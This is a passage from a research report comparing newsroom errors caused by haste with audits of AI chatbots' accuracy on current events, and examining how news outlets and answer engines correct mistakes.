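On 18 April 2013, three days after the Boston Marathon bombing, the *New York Post* filled its front page with a photograph of two spectators carrying bags and the headline "Bag Men". The text below it said that federal authorities were looking for the pair. They were Yassine Zaimi and Salaheddin Barhoum, a high-school student, and neither had anything to do with the attack. Internet users had been circulating pictures of Barhoum, and he had already gone to the police to clear his name.

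The *Post*'s source was an email that law enforcement agencies had passed around to try to identify the men. In the article inside, the *Post* acknowledged that no direct evidence linked them to the crime. Late that afternoon the FBI released pictures of the real suspects. The *Post*'s editor, Col Allan, stood by the story, saying that the email was real and that the newspaper had not called the men suspects. The men sued for defamation in June 2013, and the newspaper settled the following year.

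Waiting a day would have prevented the damage, so it is fair to call this an error of haste. But checking each sentence against its source might not have prevented it, because the email existed and the harm came from what millions of people would infer from the picture and headline together. Corrections are also little comfort to people in this position. Columbia Journalism Review makes that point about the parents of another young man, whom people wrongly identified as the bomber, and adds that mistaken first reports can leave false beliefs that last for years.

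The second case began with an accurate *Chicago Tribune* story from December 2002, which reported that United Airlines' parent company had filed for bankruptcy. The article stayed in the online archive of a sister newspaper, the *South Florida Sun-Sentinel*. Early on Sunday 7 September 2008, when the website had few readers, a link to the article appeared in a list of popular business stories. The newspapers' owner later said that a single visit had been enough to put it there. Google's software followed the link, found no 2002 date on the page, and listed the article on Google News as new.

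On Monday morning an employee of an investment research firm found the article through Google and sent a summary to users of Bloomberg's financial terminals. United's shares fell from about $12 to $3 within minutes, before Nasdaq halted trading. They closed at $10.92, 11% below Friday's price. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011) found that the price took about six trading days to return to its expected level.

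A phone call to United or a search for a second report would have exposed the mistake in minutes. The error started when software assigned a guessed date to an undated article, though someone was certainly in too much of a hurry as well. This case is much closer than the other to how an answer engine fails. The article was true when the reporter wrote it, but retrieval presented it as today's news, so checking the summary against the article would have found no error.

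Checking before publication doesn't always work either. In January 2011 NPR, the American public radio network, wrongly reported that Representative Gabrielle Giffords had died after a shooting in Arizona. According to Poynter (2011), NPR had heard this from two sources, a sheriff's office and a congressman's office. The story would have passed a two-source rule, even though neither source was in a position to be sure.

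### Why famous errors mislead

People who argue that haste causes errors tend to cite cases like these. The cases show how this can happen but not how often, because nobody keeps a list of the hurried reports that turned out to be right. If early tips are right nine times in ten, then nine in ten stories published without checking are missing from the evidence.

Collections of newsroom blunders can also make haste look more harmful than it is, because newsrooms may publish many more fast stories than slow ones. Suppose they publish 10,000 fast stories and 1,000 slow ones, and 1% of each contain a serious error. A complete collection would then have 100 errors from fast stories and 10 from slow ones, so 91% would come from fast stories even though haste had no effect on the error rate. Errors in breaking stories are also more likely to be noticed, because these stories have large audiences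 and the truth usually comes out within hours, whereas a mistake in a long feature on pensions may never come to light.

Newsrooms seem calmer on ordinary days. A researcher sat behind journalists in eight Dutch newsrooms, four online and four in broadcasting, for shifts of seven to ten hours. The journalists sped up just before deadlines and when an agency or a rival sent out an alert, then slowed down again. They routinely confirmed names and numbers on official websites, and those in current affairs also phoned experts. They often used agency copy without checking it, and online journalists sometimes finished their checks after publishing. The researcher saw no sign that speed had generally replaced checking, and noted that little evidence supports the common assumption that it has. But most of the news was routine, nobody counted errors, and the journalists knew they were being watched.

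Beth Knobel's book *The Watchdog Still Barks* (2018) is further evidence that journalism did not simply decline. Knobel studied the front pages of American newspapers and found that watchdog reporting, in which journalists investigate people in power, grew between 1991 and 2011, even as rolling news and the web made competition on speed far more intense. Investigations are slow and expensive, so newspapers that were sacrificing quality wherever they could to keep up should have dropped them first.

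The growth may be a result of the race. Lewis and Cushion note that newspapers had largely given up trying to beat electronic media to the news. A newspaper that can't be first has more reason to offer reporting that takes time, as Pant and Trombetta's model predicts for stories that readers are willing to wait for. However, Knobel measured the amount of watchdog reporting, not its accuracy. Front pages also show what editors chose to promote, which can change even while a newsroom does less checking overall.

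### Which claims hold up

Strong evidence shows that newspapers often make small errors. It comes from several countries and seven decades, and it holds even under fairly harsh assumptions about the sources who didn't reply. Good evidence also shows that breaking news on two British channels had thinner sourcing than their other coverage.

The claim that tighter deadlines cause more factual errors is plausible but much less well established. Berry's audit supports it, as do the opinions of many sources and reporters. But the San Jose comparison found no clear effect, and the whisky story shows that habitual copying can cause the same kind of errors without time pressure.

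The claim that competition to be first makes news less accurate rests mainly on famous cases and on the models. Sources' explanations of errors suggest that the effect on ordinary stories is modest. In Maier's audit, 61% of stories contained errors. If sources were right about the causes, and the stories whose errors they blamed on scoop pressure would otherwise have been error-free, removing that pressure would have cut the share to about 57%. Under the same assumptions, removing deadline pressure would have cut it to about 49%. Both estimates depend on guesses by people outside the newsroom and cover local newspaper stories, few of which involved a close race to publish first. They may badly understate the effect in the first hours after a bombing.

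Haste therefore may not explain most of answer engines' mistakes. In the whisky and United cases, checking each claim's source and date would have helped most.

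## Measuring how often AI answers about current events are wrong

Audits from 2025 and 2026 found faults in anywhere from under 5% to 90% of AI answers about the news. The range is wide mainly because the auditors counted different things as faults. None of the figures show whether speed caused the faults, because that would require comparing fast and slow answers to the same questions.

### Six chatbots and 2,100 questions

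Suzgun and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the most tightly controlled of these audits. On each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, their software collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC News services: US and Canada, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish, and the French-language service for Africa. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the six chatbots in the audit, wrote 25 questions a day for each service. Each question had five options, and the wrong ones were close to the right answer, such as a figure for a slightly different group. One question was about the host city of the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. All six chatbots answered every question with web search available, for a total of 12,600 answers.

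| Chatbot | All questions | Hindi questions | Questions with a false premise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | not tested |

On the ordinary questions, Gemini 3 Flash made one error in about 22 answers and GPT-5 made one in about 7. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 89–91% for the other services.

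Multiple choice makes these scores higher than they would be in ordinary use, because a chatbot can rule out options or guess. On 6 April 2026, Suzgun's team asked one day's questions both with and without the options. Without them, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. The drop was about 11 points for the two Gemini models and 22 for GPT-4o mini. If a drop of about 11 points also applied in February, the best chatbot's 95.6% would become about 84%. Three AI models graded the open answers and all gave the same grade on 94.7% of them, although they could have made the same mistakes.

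Some of the recorded errors were not really errors about the news. GPT-5 selected the Ministry of External Affairs when asked which department houses India's foreign intelligence agency, but then correctly explained that the agency belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat. Errors of this kind account for 137 of the 1,497 recorded, and excluding them would raise average accuracy from 88.1% to about 89.2%. In another case, Grok 4 calculated from season-by-season figures that *Dawson's Creek* had averaged 4.95 million viewers and answered five million. The answer was marked wrong because the BBC article gave the average as about six million.

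### Which errors a check could catch

AI judges sorted the errors into eight types. In 38.8% of them the chatbot had found no relevant content, and in 32.7% it had answered from a related source with different details. For example, Gemini 3 Pro put US tariff revenue for the previous year at $320 billion, a figure from other reports, while the BBC article gave $240 billion.

A fast consistency check of the kind described earlier, which compares a draft with its source page, could have caught at most 17.5% of those errors. It could have caught the 8.2% in which the model replaced what it had retrieved with its own reasoning. It might also have caught the 9.3% in which the model misread the right page, attached a fact to the wrong person or place, or dropped a qualifier such as "proposed".

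These shares are approximate. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. Because outsiders can't see the engines' search logs, a judge often can't tell whether an engine answered wrongly because it searched badly, couldn't open the right page, or found that page but ranked it too low.

### How much the fast model's lead says about speed

Gemini 3 Flash, which Google designed for speed, beat the slower Gemini 3 Pro by 1.9 percentage points. With 2,100 questions each, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But Flash wrote the questions, which Suzgun and colleagues estimate could have given it an advantage of up to about a point. If the advantage was a full point, chance could easily explain the rest of the gap.

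About 60% of Flash's overall lead also comes from one language, Arabic, in which Flash scored 97.7% and Pro 90.9%. In English, French, Russian and Turkish, Flash was ahead by just two questions out of 350 in each language. If faster models were generally better at news, the lead should be more even across languages.

One reason a slower model might do worse is that it replaces retrieved evidence with its own reasoning. In the audit, Pro did this in 21.2% of its errors, compared with 6–10% for the other chatbots. That is about 28 errors for Pro and between 5 and 9 for Flash, a difference that would explain roughly half of the 40-question gap between them. For example, when Pro was asked when a town councillor had learned that his wife was safe after a school shooting, it calculated 15:30 from the start of the lockdown and its reported length, but according to the article he learned after 17:00.

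It is also unclear whether Flash did less checking. It cited an average of 4.0 pages per answer, the most of any chatbot, and gave at least one citation in 98.3% of its answers, compared with 84.7% for Pro. If Flash also retrieved more pages, its lead would support searching more, even though it is the faster model.

The result is good evidence that a faster model isn't necessarily less accurate about the news. It doesn't show that a provider can shorten either model's work without losing accuracy, because Flash and Pro differ in much more than speed.

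### False premises, and true ones that sound false

For the last column of the table, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about US and Canadian news. For example, one article reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation. The chatbots could choose "Insufficient information to answer", and accuracy in this column is largely how often they did.

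How often a model noticed a false premise was only partly related to how often it answered correctly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises and Claude 78%, but both often still chose a wrong answer. Grok flagged only 59% yet had the best accuracy. GPT-5 flagged 36%. With 100 questions per model, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points either way, so GPT-5 is clearly less accurate, but the order of Gemini and Claude is uncertain.

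A test by the American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, had a more encouraging result. The testers put 30 questions based on state propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026). Russia had shelled a monastery in Kyiv in June, and pro-Kremlin accounts had blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot caught the falsehood. Overall, the chatbots mostly pushed back, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The AI summaries above search results did less well but still pushed back more often than not.

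Search summaries have to appear alongside links that load almost at once, so this result fits the idea that a faster product checks less. But the products also use different models and different rules for when to write an answer. If a product resists 80% of the falsehoods across 30 questions, its score has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

The chatbots probably did better in NPR's test because it used claims that governments had spread widely. Reporters have a reason to rebut such claims, and an engine that searches can find the rebuttals. Nobody had published a correction of the false attribution in the Heritage Foundation question, because it appeared nowhere else. A chatbot that searched for an answer could easily find the genuine 53% and miss that the name had been changed. A user who misremembers who said something creates much the same problem, so a good score against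 known propaganda is weak evidence that chatbots will catch ordinary mistakes.

Both tests reward suspicion, but a suspicious engine can also reject true premises. ChatGPT and Perplexity rejected one on the morning of the Caracas raid, and they would have done so more often if their makers had tuned them only to pass tests like these. If 1 question in 20 has a false premise, an engine that catches 80% of them will catch 40 per 1,000 questions. If it also rejects 3% of true premises, it will wrongly contradict users about 29 times in the same 1,000 questions. A fair test would need surprising but true premises as well as false ones.

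### Why 45% and 95% can both be right

A study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC seems to contradict the Stanford audit. The study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions. They judged 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

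The two results look much closer when similar measures stand side by side:

| What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---:|
| EBU: any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| EBU: any significant problem | 45% |
| EBU: significant problem with sourcing | 31% |
| Suzgun and colleagues: wrong open answer, all six chatbots | about 29% |
| EBU: significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| Suzgun and colleagues: wrong option, all six chatbots | 12% |
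| Suzgun and colleagues: wrong option, best chatbot | 4.4% |

An answer can be correct and still fail the EBU's test if the linked source doesn't support it. The Stanford questions also covered one fact at a time, while the broadcasters judged whole answers. If each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, an answer with 12 claims has a 46% chance of containing at least one error. Some of the EBU's questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", also require careful attribution and have no single correct answer.

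Gemini's results show how much the choice of measure matters. The EBU found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, twice the share of any other assistant, and the BBC's reviewers used the fast Gemini 2.5 Flash. The following February, a newer Flash came first in the Stanford audit. The newer model was probably better, but most of the older one's problems were with sourcing, which a multiple-choice score doesn't measure. On accuracy alone, all four assistants in the EBU study had significant problems in 18–22% of answers.

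Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a 2026 test with an even larger spread. About 30% of all answers contained a verifiable factual error. For election answers, the figure was nearly 36%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Quoting the 90% as an error rate would overstate factual errors by a factor of two and a half. But a count of factual errors also misses cases where a chatbot gets the facts right and still lends credibility to a conspiracy theory through poor context and judgement, as Jordaan (2026) points out in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*.

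The EBU study's design could have made the assistants' error rate look too low or too high. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies' software from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access than usual. The team also had to choose the questions well in advance, which left out most stories that were still developing. On the other hand, the reviewers worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the questions included an instruction to use those organisations' reporting where possible, which gave the assistants more chances to misquote it.

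Even so, the assistants did worse on fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had struck about two months earlier, so plenty of reports had been published. Old reports with early tolls were still online, and a quick answer could rely on any of them. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one account. In one answer to the Dutch broadcasters, Copilot said that Francis was the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

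The BBC had run a smaller version of the study six months earlier. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, although the first had used paid versions of some assistants. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance in samples of 362 and 237 answers.

### The same question on another day

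Auditors who ask each question only once can't tell whether an engine is reliably right or just happened to be right that time. To address this, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results. Fact-checkers scored the answers for factuality, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and fairness on matters such as voter ID and asylum support.

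Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. However, the chatbots repeatedly presented outdated figures as current and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. In a few cases a chatbot gave inconsistent answers, and one stopped answering coherently.

Such changes are easy to misread as learning. Suppose an engine gives the wrong answer to a question 30% of the time, at random. It will be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday in 21% of weeks even if nothing about it has changed. This kind of random variation is likely, because Jiang and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same question draw on largely different pages. Testers have to ask the question several times each day to distinguish random variation from a real update. Another problem is that published corrections take time to reach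 the answers. Full Fact (2026) got false answers both before and after it published its own fact checks.

GPT-5's daily score in the Stanford audit had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, almost exactly what chance would produce from 150 new questions a day at 85% accuracy. The scores therefore show little sign of good and bad days, but they don't measure whether GPT-5 would have answered the same question the same way twice.

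Ten weeks of daily questions produce 1,540 answers per chatbot, but those answers cover only 22 subjects. They are good evidence of how stable the answers on those subjects are, but much weaker evidence of the error rate on news in general.

### Counting abstentions separately

The way an auditor counts refusals can affect the measured error rate more than the engine's accuracy does. According to NewsGuard figures quoted by the EBU, chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's test questions about false news claims in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard also found that the share of responses, counting refusals, that repeated a falsehood nearly doubled over that year, to 35%. That implies a 2024 rate of about 18% of all questions, or 26% of those the chatbots answered. Among answered questions, the error rate still rose, but only by about a third, from 26% to 35%.

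NewsGuard attributed the change partly to the addition of live search. Its analysts, quoted in Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), wrote that chatbots had become more prone to amplifying falsehoods during breaking news. Search improved some answers, but it also led chatbots to answer questions they would previously have declined, sometimes with information from unreliable websites. The pressure here is to cover an event soon after it happens rather than to reply quickly.

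A year later the scoring rule had the opposite effect. In a NewsGuard audit of pro-China claims, Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time and Western ones 24%. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) attributes most of the gap to refusals on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, which the audit counts as failures. Refusing for that reason is a serious fault, but it doesn't mislead people the way a false answer does. The Stanford team's open-answer test also marked "I could not find" as wrong, so a chatbot that gave that answer scored no better than one that made up a figure.

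Reporting factuality, abstention and length separately is easy enough. The Open Data Institute (ODI) in London did so when it tested 11 models on questions about British government services.

Any comparison of fast and slow modes needs to distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. On a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, a fast mode might give 910 right answers, 70 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, while a slow mode might give 830 right answers, 50 wrong ones and 120 abstentions. The slow mode makes fewer errors but also answers fewer questions correctly. Whether that is an improvement depends on the subject and on how many of the 120 abstentions came when nobody yet knew the answer.

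### A test for a speed effect

The best test would give the same questions to a fast and a slow mode from one provider, ideally using the same model with more or less time. ChatGPT's Think button suits this because it keeps the same model. A tester would send each question to both modes at the same moment, from the same place, using new accounts. For every answer, the tester would record how long the first word and the complete reply took, whether the engine searched, and which pages it cited.

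The tester would repeat each question at fixed intervals after the first report of an event, for example at 30 minutes, 2 hours, 8 hours, 24 hours and 3 days. Each interval needs its own answer key, based on what reliable sources had established by then. Otherwise an engine that correctly gave an early death toll would be marked wrong once the toll rose. The Stanford audit asked its questions at about 3 pm local time, so some events were an hour old and others were most of a day old.

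The intervals would help separate the possible causes. If the slow mode is more accurate two hours after an event, when several reports exist, it is probably using the extra time to find or compare them. If both modes are wrong at 30 minutes and right the next day, the information wasn't available yet, and only abstaining would have helped. If both are still wrong after three days, the cause is probably the search index or errors that newspapers copied from one another.

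The number of questions depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. If the two modes have error rates *p₁* and *p₂*, each needs about

7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

questions. The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For error rates of 5% and 7%, the term in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.0651 = 0.1126. Dividing by 0.0004 and multiplying by 7.84 gives 2,207, or about 2,200 questions per mode. At the Stanford team's rate of 150 a day, that would take 15 days.

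| Slow mode's error rate | Fast mode's error rate | Questions per mode |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,100 |
| 16% | 18% | 5,500 |

The last row applies to open answers, which have higher error rates and are closer to what users see. Detecting the same two-point gap in them takes two and a half times as many questions. A tester needs the full number of questions at each of the five intervals to detect the gap separately at each one.

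Asking both modes the same questions can reduce the total considerably, because only questions that one mode gets right and the other gets wrong show a difference between them. If only the fast mode is wrong on 3.5% of questions and only the slow mode is wrong on 1.5%, about 980 questions are enough. Asking many questions about each event raises the total, since an engine that misses the main report may get all of them wrong. With ten questions per event and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the 2,200 rises to about 4,200.

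Grading could be the hardest part. Reviewers in the EBU study sometimes needed several hours to check one answer, which would be impossible for thousands of answers. AI judges are far cheaper, and Forum AI adjusted its own until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. But if a judge marked 14% of correct answers as wrong and 14% of wrong answers as correct, true error rates of 5% and 7% would be measured as 17.6% and 19.0%. Detecting that 1.4-point gap would take about 11,300 questions per mode. Short factual questions with answers fixed in advance avoid most of this problem, and people could then check the disputed cases.

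Of the audits described here, the Stanford team's comparison of Flash and Pro is closest to this design, but it compared two models rather than two settings of one model. It also used the providers' APIs, with search available, so it didn't test the consumer app's automatic routing, which probably caused ChatGPT's error in January.

Publisher blocking could distort even a well-designed test. The BBC tries to keep AI companies from copying its pages without permission. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude and GPT-5 almost never did. According to Stanford HAI, Gemini 3 Flash cited it in 6.9% of answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 4.1%. That is a difference of nearly 60 answers, and Flash beat Pro by only 40. Citing the BBC doesn't prove that a chatbot read the article a question was based on, but taking all the questions from one publisher favours engines that can reach its articles.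 Blocking can also affect one provider's two modes differently if the slow mode tries to open pages and the fast mode relies on search extracts. Using questions from many publishers, including some that allow access, would reduce the problem.

Question wording can also hide the effect of speed on accuracy. The Stanford questions began with the date and asked for a specific detail, which may prompt a search that a user's vague question would not. The answer options also give an engine five precise phrases to look for. A fast mode could do well only with that help, so a tester should include questions as users type them. Servers in the United States may also have steered Hindi questions towards English pages.

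A clear gap between the modes would show how much accuracy a faster default loses, but not whether competition led the provider to choose it. To find that out, testers would have to run the test continuously and compare errors before and after a provider changed its settings or a rival became faster. OpenAI's accidental cut to ChatGPT's Extended thinking time in January 2026 would have been an ideal case. It lasted 25 days, long enough for 3,750 questions at the Stanford team's rate, and testers could have used the unchanged Instant mode as a control for easier or harder news.

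## Correcting wrong answers after they have been given

Some journalists defend publishing quickly by arguing that they can fix mistakes afterwards. Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* quotes the writer Mathew Ingram, who argued that it is fine to publish something short and then update and correct it, as news agencies do. Many bloggers add that online readers soon point out errors. An answer engine could similarly reply at once and check its answer later.

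Correcting wrong answers afterward works only if someone notices the error, the publisher acknowledges it, and the correction reaches the people who were misled before they act on the answer. A correction the next morning may be soon enough for a student writing about a treaty, but not for a driver choosing an evacuation route.

### Why newspapers correct so few errors

Scott Maier, who ran the large American accuracy audit, also studied what newspapers did about their errors. Researchers collected 3,600 stories from ten newspapers and asked a source in each to check the facts. About 69% replied, according to Slate, and they found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers corrected 23 of those stories, or 1.9%, and none corrected more than 4.2%.

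Most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong age or job title, and Maier accepted the sources' claims of error without checking them. But sources said they had told the newspaper about the errors in 130 of the stories, and only four of those got a correction. That is 3.1%, compared with 1.7% of the stories whose source hadn't complained. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Most errors went uncorrected, and sources complained about only 11% of the flawed stories. They may not have noticed some errors until Maier asked them to look. Many thought the mistake was too small to matter. Others expected a correction to do little good or feared that the newspaper would retaliate.

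The newspapers rejected or ignored nearly all the complaints they did get. Honest disagreement explains some of this. In Tillinghast's San Jose study, reporters accepted 46% of the factual errors that sources alleged. At that rate, the newspapers would have accepted about 60 of the 130 complaints. Newswatch's *New revelation* lists other explanations that Maier considered, including sources not knowing whom to tell and journalists not wanting to admit mistakes in public. *The Washington Post*'s ombudsman found hundreds of unanswered correction requests in 2009, a few from 2004.

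Fixing only one of these problems would have achieved little. If every source had complained and the newspapers had still corrected 3.1% of the stories, they would have corrected about 38 of the 1,220. If they had instead corrected every story that its source complained about, the total would have risen to 149, or 12%.

The number of corrections a newspaper publishes is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *The New York Times* averaged one a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate attributes the increase to the newspaper inviting complaints by email and telephone. When NPR adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in a month as in the previous two years. Someone comparing answer engines should therefore not count a long list of corrections against a provider.

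### What corrections do to belief and trust

A correction can work very well on people who see it. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed containing a false report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC that a man from Toronto had become an executioner for ISIS. Participants then saw a retraction by the CBC, a message from a third party questioning the story, both, or neither. Among people who saw neither, 63.3% thought the claim was accurate, compared with 53.2% after the third party's message and 19.0% after the retraction.

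The retraction also lowered trust in the CBC, by 0.11 points on a four-point scale. The third party's message lowered it by 0.06, and the two together lowered it by 0.14 to 0.17, depending on which came first. These losses are small, but they give a news outlet a reason not to retract a story whether or not others have questioned it, because retracting lowers trust by roughly 0.1 points either way. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* describes a similar problem in Chile, where political fact checks corrected people's beliefs but made them trust the news less.

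Participants in these experiments were shown the correction. Outside the laboratory, corrected stories never reach as many people as the originals, according to News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019). If one reader in ten had seen the CBC's retraction, false belief across the whole audience would have fallen only from 63.3% to about 59%.

Surveys can overstate how well corrections work. The American Press Institute's *How false information spreads and gets corrected on Twitter* reports that 43% of users who had seen a false tweet learned the truth from a later tweet by the same source. But people who never found out that a tweet was false couldn't report having seen it, so the survey omits the cases where correction failed completely.

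### Edits that readers can't see

Online publishers can also change a story without telling anyone. For *The Times They Are A-Changin’*, Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues saved 608,723 articles from 17 publishers when they were published and compared them with later versions. About 27% had changed. Of those, 40.5% carried a sign of an update, often just a new label beside the date, and on average fewer than 5% had a note explaining the change.

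Many of the edits were harmless, since publishers fix spelling and add details as events develop. But at most of the publishers, 15–25% of the changed paragraphs no longer followed from the original version. One article reported that Russian officials were forcing 60,000 people from Kherson to the western side of the Dnipro river, and the publisher later changed "western" to "eastern".

An answer engine that read the first version would have given users the wrong side of the river. The new version would help the next person who asked, if the engine opened it. However, an engine searching for a correction notice would probably not find one, and could detect its mistake only by comparing the new version with a saved copy of the first.

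### Why an answer is harder to correct than an article

A newspaper can correct a story by adding a note to the page that all its readers visit. An answer engine has no such page, and it may have told ten thousand people the same false thing in different words, each in a private conversation. The people best placed to spot the error may never see it, because users usually don't know the answers to their own questions, and a person whom an answer describes wrongly is unlikely to be the one asking. Even people who can recognize an error may not report it. Maier's sources knew their own names and jobs, and most still didn't complain when a story contained errors.

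A fix may also apply to only some wordings of a question. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that AI Overviews were giving normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that Google then removed the summaries for two searches, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", but a search for "lft reference range" still produced one. According to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*, several hours after the *Guardian* published this finding, none of the variations it had tested showed a summary, but Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode.

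Google told the *Independent* that its clinicians had found much of the information accurate, and that it doesn't comment on individual removals. Users who had read the summaries therefore got neither a correction nor a public explanation of what was in dispute. Publicity seems to have prompted the removal. Brookings' *Corrections When the News Media Make Mistakes* describes a similar pattern in broadcasting, quoting a former CBS News executive who said that on-air corrections usually followed a public commotion or a complaint from someone important.

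Even a thorough fix is hard to confirm, because an engine can give different answers to the same question. A tester who asks a question 59 times and gets no wrong answers can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 5%. At a 5% error rate, about 500 of every 10,000 people who ask the question would still get a wrong answer.

### Full Fact's tests before and after its fact checks

In February 2026 Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims just before it published its fact checks, and again afterwards. Its reporters wrote a neutral question for each claim and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. In August it published the results, which list 39 major errors from the first five months. Of these entries, 33 date from before the fact check came out and six from after, and some cover several chatbots.

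Publishing a fact check often helped chatbots correct their answers. Several had said that a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window was real, and all of them changed their answers. Grok used Full Fact's article to correct itself about an AI-generated picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances, and one Gemini model did the same with a false story that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. But two Gemini models still said that a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was real, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of people forming a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

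A chatbot can also replace one error with another. Grok correctly said that Britain's prime minister had not banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the country, but attributed an invented remark to Mamdani. After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the remark but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor. A tester who looked only for the original error would have counted this answer as fixed.

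OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer access rather than the consumer products, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and said the chatbot "consistently debunked" them. That is a fair reason not to apply the results to every Gemini user. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, so the result doesn't show how the website answered before the fact checks existed.

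The tests also had no comparison group of false claims that Full Fact left unchecked, so some answers may have improved by chance or because other outlets had covered the story. The evidence is strongest where a chatbot cited the fact check, but even then it concerns only new answers. Nothing in the tests suggests that anyone who got the earlier, wrong answer heard about the change.

### What providers do now

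The main providers rely on users to report errors. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* tells users to click a thumbs-down icon and then "Report a problem", which sends Google the search and its results. In *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?*, Gomez directs Perplexity users to a flag icon, a support ticket or an email address, and asks for the web address of the question and the result they expected. The problems she lists include "outdated information".

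OpenAI also has a thumbs-down button and a web form, but its instructions for reporting content mainly cover material that breaks the law or its terms of use. The company says its Model Quality team may review websites that users report and filter out unreliable ones.

Google prefers broad repairs to fixing searches one at a time. After the errors about rocks and glue in 2024, it made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and forum advice. It also removes individual summaries that break its content policies. A broad repair is better suited to a system where users can ask the same question in different words, but it takes longer to design than a removal.

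A publisher's correction can't reach Google's AI answers until Google has collected the new version of the page, because its AI features can only use pages in its search index. People can use Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool* to request an updated search result when a page has changed significantly or disappeared. The request fails if the wrong information is still on the page.

All these measures improve future answers. None of the providers' instructions mentions contacting people who have already read a wrong one.

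### How a correction procedure could work

The provider of an answer engine has one advantage over a newspaper because it can know who received each answer. A correction procedure that used this knowledge would have five steps, and the Kherson article is a good test of them.

The provider would begin by logging each factual claim with the passage it came from, the page's address and the time. A billion answers a day, with three claims each and a kilobyte per claim, would need about three terabytes of storage a day, a modest amount for a large technology company. The risk to privacy is more serious, because the log would connect people's accounts to their questions about illness, debt and politics. Publishers make most edits within a couple of days, so the provider could delete the connection to accounts after a month and still catch most of the changes. The log would fail when the engine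 had taken a claim from one page and cited another, because the provider would watch the wrong page.

Software would detect a changed fact by reopening the page, comparing it with the stored passage, and flagging changes in meaning. This can cost far less than checking every answer. At the earlier price of 0.56 cents a check, checking a claim separately in 10,000 answers would cost $56, while checking the one passage behind them all would cost 0.56 cents. False alarms are a bigger problem than cost. Tsoukaladelis and colleagues used an early language model, GPT-3, which agreed with their judgement about 90% of the time. If 200 of 1,000 changed paragraphs have a new meaning, and software classifies 90% of each kind correctly, it will flag 180 real changes and 80 harmless ones, so almost a third of its alarms will be false.

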